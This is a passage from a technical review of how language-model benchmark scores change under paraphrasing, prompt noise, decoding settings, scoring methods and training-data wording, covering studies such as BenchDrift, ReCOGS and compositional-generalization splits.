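Instructions to the rewriting model can also change an item's meaning. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 questions. They instructed it to avoid negations, which is risky for questions like "Which of these is not a mammal?". They also instructed it to complete sentence fragments in a natural way. In HellaSwag, one of the six benchmarks, the model being tested must choose the right ending to an unfinished description.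 If the paraphrase already includes an ending, the right option may no longer fit.

Lunardi and colleagues leave manual checking of their paraphrases to future work. As evidence that the paraphrases are sound, they show that models gave more distinct answers as paraphrases were added, whatever the order. But adding a paraphrase can't reduce the number of distinct answers, so faulty paraphrases would give the same result.

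Romanou and colleagues used a better method. Three annotators rated GPT-4o's paraphrases from 1 to 5, and about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5. The researchers included deliberately bad paraphrases (about 5% of the sample) to check that the annotators used the whole scale. Their widely quoted figure of 99.8% for preserved meaning comes from a separate check of typos, deleted words, and split or merged words, not of the paraphrases.

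The most direct check is to have people who know the subject answer the rewritten items without seeing the originals. If they do as well as a similar group does on the originals, the rewriting probably hasn't made the items harder. The people checking shouldn't know which items the model got wrong, or they may look harder for faults in those. It also helps to estimate how much the remaining faults could lower the score. If 5% of rewrites are unanswerable, a model that scored 80% on four-option questions would lose about 3 points from those items alone, because its accuracy on them would fall to the 25% expected from guessing (0.05 × 55).

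### Why estimates differ so much

Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, tested two 7-billion-parameter models on about 600 ARC science questions, with each model answering questions that the other had paraphrased. The models scored 6 to 10 points lower on the paraphrased questions. Automatic checks covered only whether each new question was non-empty, different from the original and long enough. Navarro Carranza also read some of the paraphrases and found cases of added or missing information.

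| Study | Text reworded | Check on meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kostić and colleagues, synonyms | Question and options | Instructions to the rewriting model | 7.7 points lost on MMLU |
| Kostić and colleagues, structure | Main clauses | Grammar rules and instructions | 1.6 points lost on MMLU |
| Navarro Carranza | Question | Length and format, with some manual reading | 6 to 10 points lost on ARC |
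| Lunardi and colleagues | Question | No manual check | 28 of 34 models did worse on MMLU |
| Chataigner and colleagues, controlled rewrites | Question | Automatic filters | From a 2.2% loss to a 2.1% gain on MMLU |
| Romanou and colleagues | Question | Human ratings of a sample | From a 5.7-point loss to a 3.2-point gain over six benchmarks |

The percentages from Chataigner and colleagues are relative to the original score. For example, Gemma 3 12B's score fell by 1.4% with their controlled rewrites and by 2.9% when the rewriting model had no rules to follow. If the original score was about 70%, those are losses of about 1 and 2 percentage points.

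The same models did much worse in the study by Kostić and colleagues, so differences between models can't be the main explanation. There, Gemma 3 12B lost 8.7 points on items reworded with synonyms and 2.4 on items with new sentence structure. Llama 3.3 70B lost 9.3 points with synonyms, compared with 0.8 in the study by Romanou and colleagues, though the 0.8 is an average over six benchmarks.

Rewording the options probably explains much of the difference. In many exam questions, the right option is a technical term, and replacing it does more damage than rewording the question around it. Kostić and colleagues have published their rewritten benchmarks, so anyone could test this by pairing the new questions with the original options.

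Some methods also dilute the measured effect. When none of the rewrites passed their filters, Chataigner and colleagues kept the original sentence, which can't lower accuracy. The eight MMLU subjects they used are small, too. Accuracy on abstract algebra fell by nearly 12% when sentences changed between active and passive, but that subject has only 100 questions, so the fall could come from half a dozen answers.

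The count of 28 out of 34 models may overstate the effect. Lunardi and colleagues made 1,000 random mixes of original and reworded questions, and counted a model as worse if its original score was above the middle half of its scores on those mixes. With thousands of questions, a model scores about the same on every mix, so even a small drop counts. The models' average accuracy was about 59% on the original questions and 54% on the reworded ones, though the two averages may not cover exactly the same questions.

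Finally, a rewriting model may make the wording more familiar to the models being tested. Romanou and colleagues suggest this as one reason why some models improved, because language models tend to standardise language and other models may process that style more easily. In that case, a small loss on machine-written paraphrases wouldn't guarantee a small loss on questions from real users.

### Do rankings survive rewriting?

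Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. It is the share of pairs of models in the same order in both rankings, minus the share in the opposite order. Kostić and colleagues call the leaderboards brittle. They report a τ of 0.98 on MMLU, 0.93 on SQuAD and 0.89 on AMEGA when the items are reworded with synonyms, and 0.99, 0.87 and 0.87 when their sentence structure is changed.

With 23 models there are 253 pairs, so a τ of 0.87 means that about 16 pairs changed order, and a τ of 0.98 means that two or three did. These swaps may be between models that were nearly tied. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4.1 Nano fell from 8th to 12th on SQuAD after words were replaced with synonyms. The scores for similarity of meaning fit that fall, and by those scores the models in 8th and 12th place were only 0.4 points apart before the rewriting and 0.5 after it.

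Lunardi and colleagues report a τ above 0.9 on all six benchmarks and conclude that rankings are mostly stable. But their models' average scores ran from 24% to 87%, and a loss of a few points can't reorder models that far apart. The two studies report similar numbers and differ mainly in how they describe them. In both, rewording usually preserves a large gap between models but may erase a gap of a point or two.

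Rewording the instructions can have a larger effect. In *State of What Art?* (2024), an early argument for testing with many prompts, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues paraphrased the task instructions but not the test items. They tested 20 models on 39 tasks. People accepted 84% to 90% of the automatic paraphrases, and the researchers discarded the rest. Model rankings from different instructions agreed strongly on only two of the 25 tasks with automatic paraphrases. One OpenAI model was the best of four with one instruction and the worst with another that meant the same.

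One likely reason is that a new instruction affects every item in the same way, whereas some of the effects cancel out when each item gets its own rewrite. Mizrahi and colleagues also tested each instruction on only 100 items. The standard error with that many items can reach 5 points, so some of the reordering is probably noise.

### Rewording only the answer options

Likelihood scoring, which takes the option that the model considers most probable as its answer, puts a correct option at a disadvantage if its wording is unfamiliar. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, proposed a method called ParaEval to deal with this. It generates about five paraphrases of every option and gives each option the score of its most probable version:

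score of option i = max over versions j of log P(version j of option i | question).

The model's answer is the option with the highest score.

To test the method, the researchers trained one model with a billion parameters on English web text and another on the same text after machine translation into Spanish and back. The translation changes the wording of the training data while mostly preserving its facts, which Kim and colleagues could not do by comparing web collections.

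| Benchmark | Scoring | Original English | Back-translated English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | Standard | 72.3% | 70.0% | 2.3 |
| | ParaEval | 70.4% | 70.3% | 0.1 |
| HellaSwag | Standard | 44.5% | 40.1% | 4.4 |
| | ParaEval | 41.5% | 42.7% | −1.3 |

This is fairly direct evidence that the wording of the training data can shift a score by 2 to 4 points. Two rounds of translation may also lose some information, but that would not explain why the gap disappears or reverses when the options have more versions. However, the comparison seems to rest on one training run of each model, and both models are very small. The researchers found similar gaps between English and Spanish in open models with 70 and 120 billion parameters, and ParaEval reduced those too.

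ParaEval also lowered the original English model's scores on both benchmarks. On ARC Easy, paraphrasing raised the probability of the wrong options more than that of the right ones. Janeiro and colleagues suggest that poor phrasing had made some wrong options easy to dismiss, which would have inflated the standard score.

The paper also reports that accuracy rises by 8 to 14 points when only the correct option gets its best paraphrase. The researchers take this as a sign that many errors come from unfamiliar phrasing. But trying several wordings of the correct option and only one of each other option can only favour the correct one, even if the model has not learned the answer. The results with paraphrases for every option are more informative.

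Even there, the comparison isn't quite fair. The paraphrasing model, Claude, first answers the question. If its answer is right, that answer becomes an extra version of the correct option, while the wrong options get no equivalent. Some paraphrases also change the knowledge being tested. In one of the paper's examples, models preferred "Streak test" to "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile". Recognising a test's name takes different knowledge from recognising its description, which is the same problem as with "Ladder of necessities".

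### When rewriting raises the score

Rewriting can also show that a score was deflated, if simpler wording lets a model solve problems it had failed. In one example from Williamson and colleagues, Polly can throw a javelin 400 feet, or three times as far while holding a gemstone. The problem asks how far outside a dragon's 1,000-foot ring of flames she can stand and still hit it. The model answered 1,200 feet, the length of the throw with the gemstone. After a rewrite that shortened several phrases and used the present tense, the model gave the right answer, 200 feet.

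The researchers reworded only the problems that each model had failed, so they counted answers that changed from wrong to right but could not count changes from right to wrong. On GSM8K, for example, Llama 8B solved 103 more of the 1,319 problems after the rewording. It had originally solved about 995, so if rewording those had made it fail a tenth of them, its score would hardly have risen.

That many answers could quite possibly flip in the other direction. Lunardi and colleagues found that the same model gave more than one answer to 15% to 30% of questions across six wordings. Williamson and colleagues also checked the meaning of only ten rewrites, all of which the model had solved. A rewrite that gave away part of the solution would be more likely to be among those the model solved. To measure deflation properly, an evaluator should simplify every problem, including those the model already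 solves, and count flips in both directions.

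## Separate wording effects from noise and scoring faults

Models change some of their answers whenever a prompt changes, even if the question's wording stays the same. An evaluator who rewrites a test will therefore always find some changed answers. It is hard to tell which of them come from the new wording, which from chance and which from faulty marking.

### How BenchDrift counts changed answers

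*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on 500 problems each from GSM8K, MMLU and MATH-Hard. Its method, BenchDrift, uses three other language models. One rewrites each problem in many ways, such as making it more polite, setting it on a farm or splitting it into a series of questions. A second discards any rewrite it classifies as having a different correct answer. The model under test then answers the original and each remaining rewrite once, and a third model marks the answers.

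A problem shows negative drift if the model solves the original but fails at least one rewrite. It shows positive drift if the model fails the original but solves at least one rewrite. With both as shares of all problems, there are three scores:

- The reported score is the share of original problems that the model solves.
- The worst score is the reported score minus negative drift, which is the share of problems that the model solves in every version.
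- The best score is the reported score plus positive drift, which is the share that it solves in at least one version.

Microsoft's Phi-4 had a reported score of 93.4% on GSM8K, a worst score of 38.2% and a best score of 99.2%. Across all 24 model-benchmark pairs, the gap between worst and best scores averaged 74.7 points. Thakur and colleagues conclude that a score from one phrasing is not a stable estimate of what a model can do.

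### How low the worst score could fall by chance

A worst score can be very low even if rewording does no harm on average, because one wrong answer on any version of a problem makes the model fail that problem. If Phi-4 had an independent 93.4% chance of answering each phrasing correctly, its chance of getting all n phrasings of a problem right would be 0.934ⁿ.

The paper gives two figures for the average number of rewrites per problem, "roughly 13" and 20.2, which makes about 14 or 21 phrasings including the original. The expected worst score would be 38% with 14 phrasings and 24% with 21, although average accuracy on the rewrites would still be 93.4%.

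This calculation exaggerates the role of chance, because it treats every problem as equally risky. In practice, a model gets some questions right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, where p is the model's average accuracy, fits the spread of accuracy across questions well. With that distribution, the chance of n right answers in a row is

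p × (p + 1)/2 × (p + 2)/3 × … × (p + n − 1)/n.

| GSM8K scores | Worst | Reported | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4's actual scores | 38.2% | 93.4% | 99.2% |
| Chance only, all problems equally risky, 14 phrasings | 38% | 93.4% | 100% |
| Chance only, all problems equally risky, 21 phrasings | 24% | 93.4% | 100% |
| Chance only, Beta distribution, 14 phrasings | 80% | 93.4% | 99% |
| Chance only, Beta distribution, 21 phrasings | 78% | 93.4% | 100% |

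Wang fitted the distribution using answers to unchanged questions, so it is only a rough guide to rewrites. But it suggests that chance alone would not lower Phi-4's worst score to 38%, and that some of the rewrites reduced its accuracy. The worst score alone can't show this, because a model that is equally accurate on the rewrites and the originals could also have a worst score of 38%.

The worst score also depends on how many rewrites the evaluator tries. When Thakur and colleagues used one random rewrite per problem, they found only 30% of the problems whose results changed with the full set. They found 74% with five rewrites and 93% with ten. Worst scores from tests with different numbers of rewrites are therefore not comparable.

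### Why strong models lose more than they gain

Thakur and colleagues report that weak models gain more from rewording than they lose, while strong models lose far more than they gain. The difference between losses and gains correlated with the reported score at 0.98.

When problems are reworded, a strong model loses more than it gains, mostly because it can lose only problems it originally solved and gain only problems it originally failed. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 94.8% on GSM8K, so it could gain at most 5.2 points. It gained 4.2 and lost 56.8. Over many rewrites, chance alone would make a strong model lose more than it gained.

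A fairer comparison is the share of originally solved problems that a model still solves in every version. By this measure, the stronger model, GPT-OSS-20B, is much more robust on GSM8K. Its share is 40%, compared with 6% for Mistral-7B, which had a reported score of 48.4%.

The paper's trend line shows a small sign of real harm, though. If rewording only added noise, losses and gains should be about equal for a model that scores 50%. On the trend line, losses exceed gains by about 7 points at that score.

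### Why setting the temperature to 0 doesn't help

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At 0, the model always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Thakur and colleagues used this setting so that differences between repeated runs could not explain the drift.

Setting the temperature to 0 stops a model's answers from varying on one phrasing, but it doesn't make them any less likely to vary between phrasings, because a rewrite is a new prompt. For example, a model that would answer a question correctly 60% of the time at a normal temperature may, at temperature 0, give the same answer each time it gets the same text, but a trivial edit could change that answer.

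Wang found that lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.2 on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, reduced the noise from repeated answers to the same question. The total noise stayed the same because the results varied more from question to question.

Even identical prompts can get different answers at temperature 0. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition slightly affects the total. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that this order can depend on which other prompts are in the same batch. The number format can also change the output. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), Du, Khan and colleagues got different outputs when they ran the same model on the same hardware in two 16-bit formats.

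These differences are tiny, but they matter when two tokens are almost tied. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers differed from that word on.

Yuan and colleagues ran four small models with 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. On AIME'24, a short maths competition test, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 points across the 12 set-ups. The spread was about 1 point on MATH500, a larger test, and 32-bit arithmetic nearly eliminated the spread. Rounding is therefore a serious problem mainly for long reasoning on small tests, and it is probably a minor part of BenchDrift's results.

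### Faulty rewrites and faulty marking

Small error rates in the tools also add up over many rewrites. If 5% of rewrites had the wrong answer or left out something necessary, about half of all problems with 13 rewrites would have at least one bad one (1 − 0.95¹³ = 49%). If the marking tool rejected 2% of right answers, a perfect model's worst score over 14 phrasings would be 75%.

No one has compared BenchDrift's rewrites or its marking with human judgements, which Thakur and colleagues call the most important open question about their exact numbers. When they repeated the study with other models as the tools, the ranking of models by fragility hardly changed, but average negative drift fell from 45.9% to as low as 34.0%. They describe this shift as within their confidence intervals, but it is as large as 11.9 points, and the intervals are at most 4.4 points either way. About a quarter of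 the measured loss depended on the choice of tools.

Models lost 48.9% of their correct answers on the most damaging kind of rewrite, which splits a problem into a series of smaller questions. In the paper's example, the original problem gives the thickness of several books and asks for the total. The paper prints the rewrite in shortened form, with questions such as "How much less thick is the third book than the second book?" but no measurements. Phi-4 replied that there was not enough information, which was correct if the full rewrite also lacked the measurements.

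Some of the reported scores are also odd. Qwen3-8B scored 48.0% on GSM8K, while the older and slightly smaller Qwen2.5-7B scored 87.6%. In another of the paper's examples, Qwen3-8B worked out the price of four apples at $3 and two oranges at $5, but failed when the problem began with "Suppose". A technical fault, such as answers being cut off, seems more likely than difficulty with that word.

The least damaging kind of rewrite only added whitespace, but it still eliminated 11.7% of correct answers. Because it changes no words, 11.7% is a rough baseline for the loss from any edit at all. This baseline does not account for the other 37 points of the loss from splitting problems into questions.

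The kinds of rewrite that hurt performance most were also fairly consistent across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.77. Chance would not produce that consistency, but all the models received the same rewrites, so it could mean that certain wordings are hard for every model or that certain kinds of rewrite are often faulty.

### Irrelevant text changes answers too

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of unchanged benchmark questions. They tested eight models on up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks. Each model answered every question 20 times without the extra text and 20 times with it, at a temperature of 1.

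The average change in accuracy is the mean of Δᵢ, the change in the share of right answers to question i. Gains and losses can cancel in this mean, but not in instability, the mean of |Δᵢ|, which Zhang and colleagues also calculated. Chance alone makes instability positive, because two sets of 20 answers to the same question will rarely have exactly the same number right. To estimate this noise floor, the researchers repeatedly drew two sets of answers from the runs without extra text and compared them. They subtracted the result from every instability figure.

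| Model and benchmark | Accuracy without extra text | Change in accuracy | Instability | Average loss on worst-hit tenth of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1, MMLU-Pro | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA | 50.7% | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA | 57.2% | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

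(The last three columns are in percentage points. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.)

In most cases, accuracy barely moved while the results for some individual questions changed a lot. Gemini's gain on GPQA was an exception. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step reduced its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points. A test without step-by-step reasoning may therefore show more fragility than users would see.

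The affected questions differed between models. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. Within GPT-5.4, however, different kinds of irrelevant text, such as random web pages and earlier quiz questions, affected some of the same questions (an average correlation of 0.37). So if one model repeatedly fails rewrites of a question, it may be because its answer is unstable under any change.

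### Choosing a baseline

The simplest baseline is to give the model the same prompt again. In *SCORE*, Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) ran each prompt five times at a temperature of 0.7. Llama 3.1 405B gave the same answer all five times on only 73.4% of MMLU-Pro questions, though its accuracy barely changed. If answers differed on a quarter of the questions across five rewrites, that would be no more variation than repeating the same prompt produced.

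In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) separated the effect of rewording from noise in language models that judge other models' output. They gave each judge the same item under two wordings of the instructions, twice per wording. The effect of rewording is the judge's agreement with itself on an identical prompt minus its agreement between the two wordings. If those figures were 95% and 90%, rewording would lower agreement by 5 percentage points. The subtraction is unreliable for very noisy judges, because their self-agreement is already so low that rewording can't reduce it much further, so the researchers don't interpret results where self-agreement is below 90%.

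An evaluator needs harmless edits to measure how a model reacts to edits in general, because repeating a prompt doesn't show this. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1%. Because the two rates are so close, the first result alone isn't good evidence of gender bias.

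They then reanalysed an earlier study that had reported sensitivity to patients' gender and writing style. With paraphrases of matching length as the baseline, only 5 of 120 tests were significant, when about six would be expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The method can detect real effects, since it found clear gender bias in a different task, classifying people's occupations from short biographies.

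A test of whether paraphrasing affects scores can't use paraphrases as its baseline. Changing the whitespace or adding the same irrelevant sentence to every test item would be a better baseline.

Romanou and colleagues divided the variation in right and wrong answers into stable differences in difficulty between questions and changes within a question when they altered the prompt. The within-question variation was about half of the total for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. They ran each prompt only once, so this share includes random variation between runs, and they describe it as an upper limit on the effect of the prompt changes. Those changes also included typos and stray characters, so the share due to wording must be smaller still.

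### Is the scoring to blame?

Some researchers argue that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes more from the scoring method than from the models. They object to likelihood scoring, in which the model never writes an answer, and to extracting answers with fixed rules, which may mark "twelve" wrong if the key says "12". With either method, a new template can change the score without changing the answer the model would give a user.

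Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Gemma 2, a Google model, ranged from 25% to 90% with likelihood scoring, and had a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model marked its written answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the second method. That is impossible with 12 scores and a standard deviation of 0.5, and may be a misprint for 1.7.)

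Rankings became more stable too. This is the average rank correlation between templates for the four open-weight models:

| Benchmark | Likelihood scoring | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

On MATH, a set of competition problems, careful rules that recognise equivalent expressions worked about as well as a judge (0.96 for both, with all seven models). Fixed rules are therefore acceptable if they recognise equivalent expressions well enough.

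The results from Hua and colleagues are strong evidence that scoring faults can cause large swings in a model's total score, but weaker evidence that the answers themselves are stable. When people marked a sample of the answers, the result was the same under all 12 templates for 73% of questions overall and for only 52% on GPQA-Diamond. Better scoring steadies the average score, but many individual answers still change, much as they do with irrelevant text. The study varied the instructions and the answer format, not the wording of the questions.

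Bellibatlu and colleagues reply that the judge may also be sensitive to wording. They tested 25 judges on four tasks, and rewording the instructions reduced agreement on all four. The effect was largest when judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, where it was roughly three times the next largest. Checking an answer against a key requires less interpretation than rating coherence, so this result is a stronger argument against using judges for open-ended ratings than for maths problems.

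The objection matters most for studies that used likelihood scoring, such as Kim and colleagues' comparison of training collections. It matters less for BenchDrift, where models wrote out their reasoning and a language model marked the answers. Where the objection applies, more rewrites would not solve the problem. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains that averaging over items, prompts and repeated runs reduces the noise from each, but not the error from a fixed scoring method.

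### More informative measures

The average accuracy over all rewrites shows whether a model would score as well with other wordings. Unlike the worst score, it doesn't automatically fall as the evaluator adds rewrites. If Phi-4 averaged 93% on sound rewrites of GSM8K, its reported score would be a fair estimate for that range of wordings. If it averaged 75%, the reported score would be 18 points too high. The paper doesn't give this average, but Thakur and colleagues have published the rewrites, so anyone could calculate it by running the model on them.

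Averaging several answers to each version of a question makes small effects easier to detect. Wang estimates that two models answering each of HumanEval's 164 tasks once must differ by about 8 points for the difference to be significant, even when they are compared task by task. With enough answers per task, a difference of 2 to 4 points is significant. The same reasoning applies to comparing one model's scores on two versions of a test.

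The evaluator should also make as many trivial edits as rewrites and compare the average accuracy on the two sets. If both averages are equally far below the original score, the wording of the rewrites probably didn't cause the drop.

Finally, it helps to look for rewrites that several models fail after solving the original. If three models each lost 10% of items this way independently, all three would be expected to lose the same item about once in a test of 1,000. Twenty such items would point to something about the rewrites themselves. Someone then has to read those 20 items to see whether the new wording is unfamiliar or the rewriting tool has spoiled the question.

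## Control words and structure in the training data itself

Rewriting a test can't fully separate the effect of unfamiliar wording from the effect of harder wording. To separate them, researchers have to change only the wording of the training data. Neither the comparison of web corpora nor the fine-tuning with one template per relation did this.

### How to build the experiment

The simplest design uses two training sets that contain the same facts in different wordings, A and B. Researchers train one model on each, with the same settings and amount of text, and test both models on both wordings. Suppose these are the results:

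| | Test in wording A | Test in wording B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on wording A | 80% | 65% |
| Trained on wording B | 70% | 75% |

The first model loses 15 points when the test changes from A to B, but B may be harder. Comparing the two models on the same test controls for difficulty. On each test, the model trained on the matching wording leads by 10 points, so familiar wording adds 10 points. The other 5 points of the first model's loss come from B being harder.

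Small models can differ a lot between training runs, so researchers should repeat the training several times. They should also start from untrained models, because earlier training could have included either wording.

### Keep the words, change the combinations

Ordinary rewording changes both which words occur and how they combine. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) found a way to change mainly the combinations. They call the building blocks of a question "atoms" and their combinations "compounds".

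Suppose the training set contains "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test set contains "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?". Both sets have the same verbs, names and question patterns, but they pair the verbs with different patterns.

To measure how similar two sets are, Keysers and colleagues use the Chernoff coefficient,

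C_α(P‖Q) = Σ p_k^α · q_k^(1−α),

where p_k is the share of item k in the training set and q_k is its share in the test. It is 1 if the shares are identical and 0 if the sets have nothing in common. The two divergences are

atom divergence = 1 − C₀.₅, calculated over atoms,

compound divergence = 1 − C₀.₁, calculated over compounds.

This small example counts only pairs of a question pattern and a verb. Half of the test questions ask who produced something, and the other half ask whether someone directed something. In all three training sets, as in the test set, each verb and each pattern makes up half of the total, so the atom divergence is 0.

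| Training share of each pair that is in the test | Training share of each other pair | Compound divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 5% | 45% | 0.21 |
| 25% | 25% | 0.07 |

Including a few examples of each test pair in the training data lowers the divergence from 1 to 0.21 when α = 0.1, but only to 0.68 when α = 0.5. Keysers and colleagues chose the lower α because they thought it mattered more whether a compound occurs in training at all than whether its frequency matches that in the test data.

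The full method counts the rules that generate each question, instead of its words, and also counts larger combinations of rules. Keysers and colleagues applied it to 239,357 generated questions, mostly about films, which a model had to translate into database queries. A program built each split by adding one question at a time to the training or test set, keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02 and making compound divergence as high as possible (about 0.7).

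Three kinds of model, trained from scratch on about 96,000 questions, scored 97% to 99% on a random split and 15% to 19% on the splits with high compound divergence. The test queries were also longer than the training queries on average, but across many splits, length differences explained 11% to 22% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 81% to 88% for compound divergence.

A new combination changes the question itself, not just its wording. The random split greatly overstates how well these models handle new combinations. If users mostly ask for familiar combinations, the high-divergence score would underestimate how well the models perform for them.

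### Did familiar words inflate COGS scores?

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) also tests models on new combinations. A model reads a simple English sentence, such as "Mia ate a cake", and writes its meaning in a logical notation that records who did what to whom. The test combinations never occur in the training set, and Kim and Linzen did not try to match word frequencies.

Most test items are lexical, meaning they put a known word in a new role. For example, "hedgehog" occurs once in training, as a subject, and then as an object in the test. The other items are structural. In some, phrases like "on the plate" modify subjects, although in training they modify only objects. Others nest phrases or clauses more deeply than the training sentences do.

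A model trained only on COGS has seen "hedgehog" once, but a pretrained model has probably seen it many times, including as an object. In *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, Orhan (2021) reported that T5-base, a 220-million-parameter model pretrained on a trillion tokens of web text, scored about 83% on COGS. In *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022) argued that exposure to the words during pretraining had inflated this score.

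They replaced the 21 controlled words in both the training and test sets, then fine-tuned T5 five times on each version. In some versions, the replacements were invented strings, such as "bahufowu", that do not occur in T5's pretraining data, and the score fell to between 64% and 69%. In others, they were new vocabulary entries for which the model had no learned representation, and the score fell to between 6% and 32%.

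The researchers also tested the replacement words in the same roles as in training, to measure how hard the words themselves were. These are the results for lexical items:

| Controlled words | Role seen in training | New role |
|---|---|---|
| Real words | 97% | 96% |
| Invented strings | 70–78% | 74–80% |
| New entries, random starting values | 79% | 37% |
| New entries, average of existing entries | 38% | 7% |

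With invented strings, T5 did at least as well in new roles as in roles it had seen, so the drop in performance seems to come from the strings themselves, perhaps because the model must copy them exactly into its answer. The result therefore only weakly supports the idea that T5 had scored well on "hedgehog" because it had already seen the word as an object.

New vocabulary entries caused a large extra loss in new roles, but this may happen only when untrained entries are added to a pretrained model. In a smaller T5, the gap between seen and new roles was 3 points without pretraining and 2 to 8 points after pretraining on up to a billion tokens. The gap was large (48 points) only in the version pretrained on a trillion tokens, and that version's pretraining text came from a different source.

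Orhan also found that pretraining only on non-English text, or only on programming code, improved COGS scores, so familiarity with the English words can't be the only benefit of pretraining.

### Did the answer format deflate them?

T5 scored 0% on the COGS items where a phrase like "on the plate" modifies the subject, and other models did no better. In *ReCOGS*, Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) argued that incidental details of the notation largely caused these failures. COGS numbers each person or thing by the position of its word in the sentence, starting from 0, so the cat is x_1 in "A cat rolled Lina" and x_3 in "Lina rolled a cat". An answer is marked correct only if it uses these exact numbers, although any consistent numbering would express the same meaning.

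Wu and colleagues trained small models from scratch, 20 times for each condition, and changed one detail at a time:

- Deleting the redundant "x_" raised one model's accuracy from 62% to 81% on names that it had seen only in isolation and now had to handle as objects.
- Sentences with deeper nesting are longer, so they need position numbers that never occur in training. Joining existing training sentences together supplied those numbers without adding deeper nesting. Scores rose from near zero to well above the best published results.
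- In training, phrases like "on the plate" never have the low position numbers that they need when they modify a subject. Moving the object to the front of 5% of the sentences with such phrases raised accuracy on modified subjects from 0% to 19%.

Adding training sentences such as "A leaf painting the spaceship froze" raised that last score to 83%. But these sentences show the model that subjects can have modifiers, and the test was largely meant to check whether it could infer this, so the 19% is a better guide to the effect of the numbering.

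The revised benchmark, also called ReCOGS, removes the redundant symbols, assigns numbers at random and accepts any consistent numbering. It is harder than COGS overall. Restoring the position numbers raised scores, so the old numbering had made some items artificially hard and others artificially easy.

T5's overall score of 83% on COGS combines 96% on lexical items, where pretraining may have helped, and 5% on structural items, where the format hurt performance.

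### What followed the two COGS papers

In *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025) fine-tuned T5-base on ReCOGS, where it scored 76% on modified subjects, compared with 0% on COGS. This supports the idea that the COGS format deflated the score, though ReCOGS also has more training examples.

They also argue that the task is unfair to a model without pretraining, because training data with modifiers only on objects reasonably suggests that subjects can't have them. When the researchers added modified subjects to the training data, but only with the preposition "beside", a small model's accuracy rose from 4% to 87%. When they removed all names from subject position in training, accuracy on held-out names as subjects fell from 92% to 22%.

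In a 2024 experiment by Kim and Smolensky, adults learning an invented language extended modifiers from objects to subjects more often than chance. Jabbar and colleagues reply that adults already know a language, so the fair comparison is with a pretrained model.

In their view, pretraining doesn't compromise COGS as long as the pretraining text contains no sentences paired with the logical notation. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky had already argued that such a test instead measures whether a model can adapt to a new task when it may already know the combinations. As with training on common coding tasks, whether the earlier exposure matters depends on what the score is meant to measure, and a researcher studying unseen combinations has to exclude earlier exposure to them.

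The same problem affects models that match images with captions. In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues built test sets in which the model had seen all, some or none of the combinations in training. Accuracy fell at each step from all to none.

### Rarer structures and wholly new ones

Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, studied program synthesis, in which a model writes a program that fits example inputs and outputs. They generated about 7 million programs, all short formulas in one variable such as sin(x) × x, and trained small models from scratch on a million at a time. Each model received 1,000 input-output pairs and had to write a matching formula.

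In a density shift, every kind of program can occur in training, but some kinds are rarer there than in the test. In a support shift, the test programs are of kinds that never occur in the training data.

The density experiment used three sets of programs, one with varied structures (syntactic), one with varied behaviour (semantic) and one sampled evenly across distinct functions (diverse). The table gives the percentage of test programs that each model solved on its first attempt.

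| Training set | Diverse test | Semantic test | Syntactic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse | 19.3% | 18.9% | 19.5% |
| Semantic | 9.9% | 30.5% | 10.6% |
| Syntactic | 15.5% | 13.2% | 18.4% |

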